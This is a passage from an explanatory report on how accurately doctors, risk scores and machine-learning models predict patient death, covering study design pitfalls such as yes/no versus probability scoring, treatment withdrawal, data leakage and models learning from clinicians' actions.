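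*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* followed intensive care patients from day to day. Doctors' predictions had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for models without the doctors' opinions. Models that included those opinions reached 0.80 to 0.83, which suggests that the doctors' opinions and the measurements each contained information the other lacked.

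Longer forecasts are harder. In *Discriminative Accuracy of Physician and Nurse Predictions for Survival and Functional Outcomes*, Detsky, Harhay and colleagues (2017) asked staff in five intensive care units in Philadelphia who would be alive after six months. The study included 47 doctors and 303 patients, all of whom needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How accurately do ICU physicians, nurses predict patient outcomes?*

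Herscher, a hospital doctor who summarised the results, gives the doctors' likelihood ratios as 5.91 for a prediction of death and 0.41 for a prediction of survival, which means the predictions multiply the estimated odds of death by those numbers. In a group where 40% of patients die, a prediction of death would raise a patient's estimated risk to about 80%, and a prediction of survival would lower it to about 21%.

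### When treatment stops because doctors expect death

Intensive care doctors' predictions can affect whether their patients die. When doctors expect a patient to die, they may advise the family to stop the ventilator, and the patient then usually dies. The prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have lived with continued treatment.

Suppose doctors predict that 20 of 100 patients will die. With full treatment for everyone, 10 of those 20 would die, and so would 10 of the other 80. The doctors' positive predictive value would be 50% and their AUROC 0.69. Now suppose they withdraw treatment from all 20, and all 20 die. The positive predictive value rises to 100% and the AUROC to 0.83, although the doctors are no better at predicting who would die with full treatment. A risk score that gave some of those 20 patients a good chance of living would look wrong, and nobody could check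 whether they would have survived with treatment.

In *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, patients whom doctors gave less than a 10% chance of surviving intensive care were more likely to die there, even after the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and organ failure. Staff also withdrew ventilation, blood pressure drugs and dialysis from these patients more often. O'Brien and colleagues, discussing reports from the same research programme, the Level of Care Study, describe doctors' predictions as strongly predictive of later withdrawal of ventilation.

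Doctors' pessimistic predictions were more strongly linked to death in patients with less severe organ failure. Doctors may have noticed dangers that the measurements missed, or their predictions may have led to decisions that caused deaths. Observational data can't separate these explanations, so withdrawal of treatment may account for an unknown part of doctors' advantage over scores in intensive care. The problem is much smaller in hospices, where few patients have life support to withdraw.

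### What makes doctors more or less accurate

Doctors often predict death better over shorter periods. White, Reid and colleagues describe a study in which doctors had an AUROC of 0.75 for survival at three months and 0.57 at one year. In *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty* (August 2026), hospital teams were 76% accurate when they predicted survival of less than a month and 50% accurate when they predicted one to three months. Part of that difference may come from the categories, because a patient can die before or after a window of one to three months but can only outlive a prediction of less than a month.

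Some deaths are hard to predict even days ahead. *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death* used the SUPPORT data to look back at a model's predictions for patients who had died. A week before death, their median predicted chance of living two more months was 51%. For patients with heart failure, it was still 62% on the day before they died. Doctors' estimates were similar.

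Knowing a patient well doesn't reliably help doctors predict death. Christakis and Lamont found that doctors made more errors the longer they had known a patient, and suggested that a personal stake in the outcome might be the reason. But their example is a 12% rise in the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction for each extra year, and attachment would more naturally explain optimism. Recent contact may help, since White, Reid and colleagues cite a study in which nurses who had assessed a patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than those who had not.

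The evidence on whether experience improves doctors' predictions is mixed. The most experienced quarter of doctors in Christakis and Lamont's study made fewer errors of both kinds, but the November 2026 cancer study found no significant difference by experience. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, medical and nursing students predicted deaths in intensive care about as accurately as doctors.

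Doctors' predictions of death are more informative when the doctors are confident. When the Philadelphia doctors were confident, their likelihood ratio for a prediction of death within six months rose from 5.91 to 33, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8 to 131. In the same invented group with a 40% death rate, a ratio of 33 would raise the risk to 96%. Scott Halpern, the study's senior author, told Penn Medicine that accuracy was "even better when nurses agreed with them".

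Several people's combined predictions tend to be more accurate than one person's. If four people make independent errors of similar size, averaging their estimates halves the typical random error. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as optimism about hospice patients. People can also agree because a case is easy, which may partly explain why predictions in the student study were more accurate when more people expected a death.

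### When a model beats the score but not the doctors

The table gives AUROCs from studies that scored both doctors and a formula.

| Setting | Doctors | Formula | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, first 24 hours (Sinuff and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.63 | – |
| Intensive care, repeated predictions (*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis*) | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients, 180 days (Knaus and colleagues) | Equal to the model | 0.78 | 0.82 |
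| Heart surgery, 30 days (largest mortality study in Yang and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.78 | – |

Suppose a new intensive care model has an AUROC of 0.75 in patients like those in the first row. That would be 0.12 higher than the scores' AUROC, enough for a headline about AI outperforming the standard method, but 0.10 lower than the doctors', so the model would still rank patients less accurately than the doctors did. Withdrawal of treatment might account for some of the doctors' advantage, but nobody knows how much.

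In heart surgery, the score predicted death better than surgeons did, so a model that beats the score on similar patients would probably beat surgeons too. Even there the inference is indirect, because surgeons' AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across studies.

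## Judging a study in which doctors and a model predict the same outcome

A head-to-head study compares the model with doctors directly instead of using a risk score as a stand-in for them, but it can still be unfair to either side. Researchers decide when each side predicts, what information it gets, how doctors must answer and which patients to include. Any of these decisions can change an AUROC by more than the reported difference between the doctors and the model.

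### Same patients, same moment, same information

If doctors may skip cases, they will probably skip the hardest ones, and their score will look better than it should. *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019) had a similar problem. It compared a model called the AKIpredictor with bedside doctors in five intensive care units in Leuven, Belgium, though the outcome was serious kidney injury within a week rather than death. At admission the doctors gave forecasts for only 120 of the 252 patients, so the researchers compared them with the model on those 120. Staff collected forecasts only in office hours, so the sample had more planned admissions and fewer emergencies, and the result may not hold for patients who arrive at night.

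Timing matters because whoever predicts later knows more. In the Leuven study, the model used facts recorded up to a fixed moment, while doctors answered an average of 68 minutes after admission and 140 minutes after the time set for the first morning. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) paired each clinician's answer about a cancer patient with a model prediction made up to 30 days earlier, with a median gap of three days, so clinicians could again use later information. The gap also meant that the two predictions covered slightly different 90-day periods. Of the patients, 15.2% died within 90 days of the clinician's answer and 14.4% within 90 days of the model's prediction.

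Researchers can reasonably give doctors only the patient's chart or let them see the patient as well. A chart-only study tests whether doctors or the model make better use of recorded facts. Letting doctors see the patient tests the judgement a hospital already has, which matters more when it is deciding whether to add a model. Chart-only studies tend to favour the model, since doctors lose whatever they would have noticed at the bedside. Bedside studies can unfairly favour doctors, who may withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die and so make their own predictions come true. This problem doesn't arise when doctors make predictions from old charts.

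### A yes or no against a curve

The doctors and the model should also answer the same question. They may not in comparisons that rely on the surprise question, in which doctors say whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period. Even when the questions are identical, the form of the answer can determine which side appears to predict better.

Each threshold gives a model a sensitivity and a false alarm rate, which is the share of survivors it flags (1 minus specificity). The invented model from the start of this report, which scored 100 patients of whom 10 died, gives these pairs:

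| Threshold | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 40% |
| 10% | 24% | 80% |
| 3% | 46% | 90% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins the points on a plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate, from 0% on both to 100% on both. The AUROC is the area under this curve.

A doctor who answers yes or no supplies only one point. Suppose a doctor says that 25 of the same 100 patients will die, and 7 of them do. The doctor's sensitivity is 70% and the false alarm rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Flagging all ten patients in the model's highest risk group and a random 15 of the 20 in the next group also flags, on average, 7 patients who die (4 + 3) and 18 who survive (6 + 12), so the doctor's point is on the model's curve. A point above the curve would mean that the doctor identified more of the patients who died than the model could with the same number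 of false alarms.

A researcher who calculates an AUROC for each side will nevertheless report 0.82 for the model and 0.75 for the doctor. Yes-or-no answers leave many pairs of patients tied, and the AUROC reduces to

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2

which here is (0.70 + 0.80) / 2. The whole gap of 0.07 comes from asking the doctor for less detail.

The Leuven study allows the same check on real doctors, because they gave both a yes-or-no answer and a percentage. In the table, the figures in the yes-or-no column come from applying the formula to the published sensitivities and specificities. The other figures are the researchers' own.

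| Time of prediction | Patients | Doctors, yes or no | Doctors, percentages | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 120 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| First morning | 187 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| After 24 hours | 89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The doctors ranked patients better than the model at all three times when scored on their percentages, but would have ranked them worse at all three if scored on yes-or-no answers. None of the differences between the doctors' percentages and the model was statistically significant (p = 0.25, 0.27 and 0.09), and the doctors had extra time, so neither side clearly ranked patients better.

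The model was better calibrated, because the doctors overestimated the risk of kidney injury. At admission, acting on the doctors' estimates would have been better than flagging everyone or no one only at risk thresholds up to 26%, compared with up to 74% for the model. At present this matters little for ordinary care, because the preventive measures are safe and doctors can offer them to everyone, but it would matter for choosing which patients receive a toxic new drug.

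### Thresholds, clinicians and cases

When doctors answer yes or no, researchers must choose the predicted risk above which the model's answer counts as yes. Trying many thresholds on the test patients and keeping the one with the best result gives the model an advantage the doctors didn't have. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the threshold before the test. Another fair method is to set the threshold so that the model has the same sensitivity as the doctors. Both then identify the same share of the deaths and differ only in false alarms.

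The result also depends on which doctors the model is compared with. Senior doctors in Leuven had an AUROC of 0.85 at admission and junior doctors had 0.81; after 24 hours the figures were 0.96 and 0.90. A model that beats junior doctors could help on a night shift that they staff alone, but it might not beat senior doctors.

Most claims about "doctors" go beyond the few who took part, so a margin of error needs to allow for a different set of clinicians as well as a different set of patients. If *m* clinicians each judge the same *n* patients, the uncertainty in their average score is roughly

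variance ≈ σ²(patients) / *n* + σ²(clinicians) / *m* + σ²(mismatch) / (*nm*)

The last term reflects that each clinician does better on some patients than on others. Adding patients shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one, which reflects differences between doctors. Suppose that doctors' true AUROCs vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average of four doctors then has a standard error of 0.02, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, even if they judge a million patients. Confidence intervals that account only for variation among patients may support a claim about those four doctors, but they are too narrow for a claim about doctors in general.

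A doctor can read perhaps 100 charts for a study, so researchers often pick a small sample from a large dataset. A random sample keeps the normal mix of easy and hard patients. A sample with extra deaths or difficult cases gives more information per chart, but it changes the accuracy of both the doctors and the model. If researchers pick cases by whether the model predicted them correctly, their selection determines the model's accuracy in the comparison.

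### Four doctors and 100 patients with sepsis

van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, used the records of 1,344 adults who came to an emergency department in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Within 31 days, 174 of them (13%) died. The researchers trained a model built from decision trees on 1,244 patients and kept a random 100 for the comparison. Two consultants and two residents in internal medicine predicted who would die, using a simulated electronic record. The model's threshold was 50%, and the researchers also calculated three risk scores.

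| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.852 |
| Doctors, on average | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.735 |
| SOFA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.752 |
| abbMEDS (a sepsis score) | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.631 |
| mREMS (an emergency score) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.630 |

The model correctly predicted many more of the deaths than the doctors did, without more false alarms. Every AUROC in the table equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, to within rounding, so the researchers seem to have calculated them all from yes-or-no predictions. If so, the model's lead doesn't come from giving finer probabilities.

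The small number of deaths is a serious weakness. Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model's sensitivity of 0.92 means it identified 12 of them. The doctors identified between nine and ten on average, a difference of two or three patients. An exact 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to almost 100%. The published interval of 87% to 95% is far too narrow for 13 deaths.

The p-values for sensitivity have the same problem. SOFA identified 10 of the 13 deaths, two fewer than the model, and the paper reports p = 0.003 for that difference. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which counts only the patients on whom two methods disagree, and a net difference of two patients can't produce a p-value anywhere near that low. The p-values for the AUROCs are more believable. They ranged from 0.032 to 0.189 in the comparisons with doctors, so at least one was above the usual limit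 of 0.05, but the abstract states without qualification that the models outperformed the doctors.

The researchers repeated the comparison four times, leaving out a different doctor each time, and the model stayed ahead. This rules out one weak doctor as the cause of the result, but four other doctors might still have done better. The four doctors in the study agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa values from 0.46 to 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

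Van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have done worse because they couldn't see the patients. They cite earlier emergency department studies in which doctors' judgement had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.81. The highest is close to the model's score, though those studies involved different patients. The study provides some evidence that a model can use a sepsis patient's chart better than a doctor can, but it is too small to show how much better, and it did not test bedside judgement.

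### Seventy-four clinicians and their own cancer patients

Zachariah and colleagues had a stronger design, with far more clinicians and patients. Whenever clinicians at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, used the ordering software to choose a new drug regimen for a patient whose solid tumour had spread, they had to record whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. The 74 participants gave 3,099 answers about 2,041 patients between December 2019 and August 2021. The researchers call all of them oncologists, but 17 were advanced practice clinicians, who work alongside the doctors. A model trained on 28,484 earlier patients ran in the background. Clinicians did not see its predictions, and their answers were not fed into it.

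The clinicians' sensitivity was 30%, and the researchers set the model's threshold to match it, so both found the same share of the deaths. Of the patients the model flagged, 60% died within three months, against 35% of those the clinicians flagged (95% confidence interval for the difference, 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points). The model therefore raised far fewer false alarms, even though the clinicians knew their patients and had slightly later information. This is good evidence that the model predicted better than the hospital's own staff did when answering this question.

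The wording of the question probably didn't distort the result much. The clinicians said they would not be surprised if the patient died in about 14% of cases, close to the 15% of patients who did die, so they seem to have treated the question as a request for a forecast. They might still have been reluctant to predict death just after choosing a new treatment.

The AUROCs exaggerate the gap between the model and the clinicians. The researchers report 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the clinicians, and they note that yes-or-no answers limit the clinicians' figure. When the model's AUROC is also calculated from yes-or-no predictions, at its chosen threshold, it is (0.295 + 0.967) / 2, or 0.63. The positive predictive values are much better evidence of the model's advantage than the reported AUROCs.

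The results by type of cancer need similar care:

| Cancer | Clinicians' positive predictive value | Model's positive predictive value | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 37% | 53% | 1.7 to 32.5 |
| Gastrointestinal | 33% | 44% | 4.1 to 18.5 |
| Genitourinary, including gynaecological | 32% | 42% | −15.7 to 35.6 |
| Lung | 47% | 64% | −10.6 to 43.4 |
| Rare | 39% | 61% | −1.3 to 45.3 |

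The model did better in every row, but the difference was not statistically significant in the last three, which doesn't rule out an advantage there. In lung cancer, clinicians and the model each identified only about one death in ten. The published rates imply roughly 30 flags from clinicians and 22 from the model, too few to tell whether the model was better.

How close patients were to death matters more for how a hospital might use the model. When the researchers left out predictions from roughly the last five weeks of life, the model and the clinicians had similar positive predictive values. The model's lead therefore came mainly from patients who were already close to death, when there is less time to change a treatment plan. This may be partly because clinicians seldom revised their predictions. Among 708 patients they were asked about more than once, clinicians changed their answer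 for 31, although the correct answer changed for 155.

### Two studies from 2026

Newer models use more kinds of data, but the comparisons with clinicians are still small. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines a ten-second heart tracing with 801 facts about an intensive care patient. In the full test set, it predicted death during the hospital stay with an AUROC of 0.86. For the comparison, four clinicians received the charts and tracings of 20 patients and made yes-or-no predictions of death, kidney dysfunction, ventilation and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. Two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted the same outcomes without the tracings.

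The researchers plotted each clinician's answers as a point against the model's ROC curve, which avoids the unfair AUROC comparison. Of the 16 points, from four clinicians and four outcomes, two were above the curve, five were about level with it and nine were below. For death alone, one clinician was above, one level and two below. Both language models were also below the curve for death, though newer versions have since replaced them.

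These counts favour the new model, but 20 patients are too few to establish much. The published accuracy figures are possible only if seven of the 20 died, so missing one more death lowers a clinician's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The researchers give no confidence intervals for the clinicians. Two of the four outcomes were treatment decisions, so the clinicians had to guess what colleagues at a Boston hospital had chosen to do. Doctors elsewhere might reasonably have treated the same patients differently.

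*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that chooses which of a patient's records to retrieve and then gives a probability of death. Three intensive care clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, estimated the probability that each of 72 emergency patients would die within 30 and 90 days. Because they gave probabilities, their AUROCs can be compared with the system's. The clinicians had every record available eight hours after the patient arrived, while the system retrieved a median of 54% of them.

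The researchers deliberately included extra cases that the system had got wrong. Its 90-day predictions were wrong in 46% of the 72 cases, compared with 26% of the full dataset. This helps in studying errors but lowers the system's score. To correct for it, the researchers weighted each case so that common kinds counted for more and over-sampled kinds counted for less.

| AUROC for death within 30 days | System | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 |
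|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 72 cases as chosen | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| After reweighting | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Reweighting is the right correction, but it has a cost. If each case has a weight *w*, the effective sample size is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal. If one of ten cases has a weight of 9 and the others have a weight of 1, it is 18² / 90, or 3.6, because one patient dominates the result. For the 72 cases, the effective sample size was 14.6, so the reweighted figures are about as informative as results from 15 patients.

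Bao and colleagues conclude that the system predicted death as well as the clinicians, but their data are also consistent with a system that is clearly worse. After reweighting, the 95% interval for the difference in 30-day AUROC (the system's minus that of the clinicians' averaged forecasts) ran from −0.11 to 0.05. A claim of equality is convincing only if the whole interval falls within a margin chosen in advance. On the unweighted cases, one clinician did significantly better than the system at 90 days, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.63.

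The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from testing only three clinicians, because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the cases while keeping the same three people. If the three were a random sample of intensive care clinicians, the spread of their unweighted 30-day scores alone would give a rough 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.82 for the average clinician. The system's 0.71 is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the study whether the system is better or worse than a typical intensive care doctor.

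### When doctors see the model's prediction

A hospital is more likely to show a model's predictions to its doctors than to replace their judgement. Researchers can test doctors and a model together by combining their forecasts in a formula, or by showing doctors the model's prediction and asking for a new forecast. The older hospital and intensive care studies described earlier used formulas, and found that the combined forecasts ranked patients somewhat better than either forecast alone.

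Combining doctors' predictions with a model's can rank patients better than either alone only if the doctors and the model make different mistakes. In the Decision2Care study, the system's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 cases, and at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of them. In the other 13, most of the clinicians could have corrected the system if they had known when to trust their own judgment over its prediction.

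Flechet and colleagues used a regression to combine the doctors' risk estimates with the AKIpredictor's. The combination ranked patients no better than the doctors alone, but its estimates were better calibrated. This doesn't prove that the model contributed anything, because the doctors had consistently overestimated risk, and a regression on their estimates alone could have corrected that.

In the cancer study, 69% of the patients flagged by both the clinician and the model died within three months, compared with 60% of those flagged by the model and 35% of those flagged by clinicians. But requiring both to flag a patient reduced sensitivity from 30% to 12.5%. A stricter threshold would probably have raised the model's positive predictive value too, so a fair comparison would be between the combination and the model alone at a threshold that identifies 12.5% of the deaths.

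López Alcaraz and colleagues tested what happens when doctors revise their forecasts. They gave the four clinicians the same 20 cases again, this time with the model's probabilities. Of the 16 points, six were now above the model's curve instead of two, and five were below it instead of nine. The researchers also calculated the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose by an average of 0.12 across the four outcomes. For death, the clinicians' scores changed as follows:

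| | Alone | With the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Clinician 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clinician 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Because seven patients died and 13 survived, we can work out the counts behind the two larger gains. Clinician 1 went from finding five deaths with five false alarms to finding three deaths with none. Clinician 2 went from finding all seven deaths with eight false alarms to finding five with one. Both scored higher on this index by predicting death less often, and each missed two deaths they had caught before. This change would be an improvement if the hospital meant to withhold an operation from flagged patients, but probably a loss if it only meant to watch them more closely.

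Among the language models, GPT 5.2's index for death rose from 0.32 to 0.69, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.40 to 0.29. Nobody repeated the 20 cases without the model's probabilities, so part of any change could come from seeing a case a second time. The researchers put three of the four clinicians above the model's curve for death, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where one of the four had an index of zero and another had only 0.18.

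Doctors can also accept a model's mistakes. The Decision2Care clinicians made their own forecasts, then saw the system's predictions and rated them, though the researchers report no revised forecasts. In 84% of the reviews, the clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible, and in 66% they agreed with the system about whether and when the patient would die within 90 days. Only 54% of the system's 90-day predictions for those patients were correct.

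## What past medical records let a model see

Retrospective studies use records that hospitals collected before the research began. Researchers train most mortality models on such records and usually test them on such records too, mainly because deaths are rare. About 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals die during their stay, according to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020), so a team would have to follow about 50,000 new admissions to observe 1,000 deaths. A database provides those cases immediately, with the outcomes already known, and testing a bad model on it harms no patients.

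Using past records saves a lot of time and money. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used billing data on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals and trained their models in less than a day of computing. The researchers at City of Hope needed 20 months to collect their clinicians' answers. But old records seldom contain a doctor's estimate of the chance of death, which is one reason so many studies compare a model with a risk score rather than with doctors.

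Doctors, nurses and billing staff made these records to treat patients and to get paid. A finished record covers the whole stay, including how it ended, so researchers have to work out which parts existed when the prediction was due.

### Facts from after the prediction

Diagnosis codes are a common source of leakage, the use of information from after the moment of prediction. Hospitals summarise each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (October 2025) explains that coders typically assign these codes for billing after the patient has left. The codes also don't show when doctors made each diagnosis.

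*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (December 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis. The patient then goes into septic shock and, several days later, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, staff know only about the pain. But the finished record has codes for everything that followed, so a model that uses all those codes to predict death "at admission" is partly using the cardiac arrest to predict the death it caused.

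A single code of this kind can raise a model's score substantially. The invented model scored 100 patients, ten of whom died, with an AUROC of 0.82. Suppose the finished records of five of the ten who died include a code for cardiac arrest, and no survivor's record does. A model trained with that code will rank those five above all 90 survivors. If it ranks the other five as well as before, its AUROC rises to (1 + 0.82) / 2, or 0.91. When the model is used at the bedside, nobody has entered the code yet, so the improvement disappears.

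Some researchers still use every code from the stay. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (December 2025) predicted death in hospital from the diagnosis and procedure codes of the same admission. Its purpose was to track how hospital data change over the years, but the accuracy of such a model is weak evidence of how well it would work on the day a patient arrives.

Codes can also show that doctors no longer expect a cure. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) argues that a model for use at admission must leave out the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders, because they are strongly associated with death later in the stay. It also recommends using a flag in the American version of the codes that marks conditions the patient already had on arrival, so that researchers can keep the code for a long-standing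 cancer and drop the code for pneumonia caught on the ward.

Without the flag, researchers have to judge each code. Harris, Pimpalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Prediction for Non-cardiac Surgery Using the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, combined heart tracings with diagnosis codes to predict complications and death after surgery. They dropped four conditions that the operation could have caused: heart failure, irregular heartbeat, clotting disorders and anaemia from blood loss. Their database gave the day of each operation but not the hour, so they used only tracings from at least a day earlier. The standard list they took their conditions from also includes fluid and salt disturbances, which often follow major surgery, but they don't name these among the exclusions. Some leakage may therefore have inflated their AUROC of 0.899 for death in hospital.

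Filling in missing values can also leak later information into a model, though less obviously. Researchers often estimate a missing test result from a patient's other data. Steele and colleagues included measurements from up to two years after the starting date, as well as whether and when the patient died. They also estimated values for the training and test patients together. They suspected leakage because a random forest became much better calibrated on the filled-in data, though they called the evidence suggestive rather than decisive. The forest's ranking of patients hardly changed, so any effect on the C-index was probably small. Any leakage would also have favoured the conventional model, because it used the filled-in values and the elastic net that beat it did not.

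The same person can also end up in both the training set and the test set. Someone who goes into hospital three times in the last year of life has three records, each labelled as a death within a year. If two of them are in the training set and the third is in the test set, a flexible model may recognize the patient's unusual combination of diagnoses and repeat the label it learned in training.

In their main test, Harris and colleagues kept all of a patient's data on the same side of the split, so no patient was in both the training and test data. This mattered because some patients were admitted more than once. Their flow chart shows 28,661 people with 37,081 admissions, although the abstract gives 37,060 as the number of "patients". Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did not link one patient's stays, so some people were probably in both sets. This probably does little harm when the model predicts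 death in hospital, because a patient who dies in one stay must have survived all the earlier ones, and recognising that patient from another stay would push the model towards the wrong prediction.

The list of input variables is the best place to look for leakage. For each one, a reader can ask when staff would have known it. Diagnosis codes from the same stay, the worst value over the whole stay, and the length of the stay are suspicious in a model meant for use on the first day. When a study has more admissions than patients, the researchers should report that they split the data by patient. An AUROC close to 1 for deaths that are weeks away is also a warning, because few predictions made without leakage are that accurate.

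### Learning from what doctors did

Even when a model uses only information available at the time of prediction, much of its accuracy may come from doctors' judgment. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders tests, prescribes drugs and calls in specialists, and these actions enter the record before anyone knows how the patient will fare.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how the timing and the result of a laboratory test each predicted three-year survival. They studied 272 common types of test in all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated within one year. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite their finding about white blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection. On average, patients with an abnormal count were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual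 time. Hospitals run routine tests on almost everyone, but staff usually order a test in the middle of the night only when they are worried about the patient.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues asked how well a model could predict from such actions alone. They used the charges that hospitals recorded on the first day of a stay, which show that staff did a blood test or gave a drug. The data had no test results, vital signs or notes. They added age, sex and other basic facts about the patient and the admission, then compared their model's AUROCs with those of an earlier study that used full medical records.

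| Outcome | First-day charges and basic facts | Full records, earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

They conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients. This benchmark is useful. For predicting death, the full records were associated with fewer than half as many errors, since an AUROC of 0.89 means that 110 pairs in 1,000 are in the wrong order, and 0.95 means 50. However, the two studies covered different patients, with 216,221 at two hospitals in the earlier one. The charges model also used data from a shorter period, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of charges.

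Doctors' suspicions don't account for the whole 0.89 either. Simpler models with only the basic facts, and no charges, captured most of the signal. Some charges also depend directly on the patient's condition, as when a patient who can't breathe needs a ventilator. The study shows that a model can predict death well without any test results, but it can't show how much of a full-record model's accuracy comes from doctors' actions.

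In the study of coronary artery disease by Steele and colleagues, home visits by a general practitioner were among the most useful predictors of death in the data-driven models. Doctors make these visits to people who are too frail to come to the clinic, so the visits are a sign of frailty, not a cause of death. The researchers warn that the usefulness of this predictor depends on local rules for home visits and on how practices record them.

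Even a blank space in the record can be informative. In one of their Cox models, they gave each measurement two weights:

rate of death at time t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x + b₂m)

Here x is the measured value, set to 0 if there is none, and m is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise, so the weight b₂ reflects the risk associated with a missing result. About 64% of patients had no result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and the same share had none for total cholesterol. Patients without a creatinine result were at lower risk, probably because doctors monitor creatinine in people on certain drugs and seldom test healthy people. Patients without a cholesterol result were at higher risk. Doctors measure cholesterol as part of preventive care, which the sickest patients may not receive.

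*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) found the same kind of signal in deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test, which suggests that doctors had skipped the test in people who looked well.

A model that seems to predict death better than doctors may be relying partly on the doctors' own suspicions. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. A model that has learned to treat the order as a bad sign will raise its estimate of the patient's risk. If the patient dies, this counts as a successful prediction by the model, even though the doctor suspected the problem first. When such a model outperforms doctors, the result shows that their suspicions combined with other data predict better than their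 stated forecasts, but not that the model would do as well without those suspicions. The model may also lag behind the doctor. If the troponin result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still gives a high risk because the test was ordered.

A defender of these models can fairly reply that the source of a signal doesn't matter if it is available when the prediction is made. A hospital that wants accurate risks has no reason to ignore the information in a midnight blood test, and a doctor who reads a colleague's notes uses the same kind of clue. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept this for some purposes, such as planning staffing or giving patients a numerical prognosis.

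The reply is right about accuracy, but it doesn't show that such a model could replace doctors' judgement or warn them of dangers they haven't noticed, because the model's accuracy depends on their having noticed. Its accuracy also depends on doctors continuing to behave in the same way. If a hospital starts giving everyone a troponin test on arrival, the order no longer means that anyone is worried.

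A paper's list of inputs often shows that its model depends on doctors' decisions. The list may include orders, prescriptions, numbers of tests or markers for missing values. The most helpful papers measure this dependence. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026) acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and uses control analyses to estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

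### When good treatment hides a danger

Doctors' actions also change who dies. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana and colleagues recount, one program learned from the records that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

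Suppose that all patients with asthma and pneumonia go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, but that 20% would die if treated at home. Suppose also that 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on these records will correctly give the asthma patients a risk of 5%. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to admit will send them home because their predicted risk is the lowest, and 20% of them will die.

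No test on past records would reveal the error, because the asthma patients in the test set also went to intensive care. Removing asthma from the model would make its predictions for those patients less accurate and probably lower its AUROC. The model predicts who dies under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know who would die without that care.

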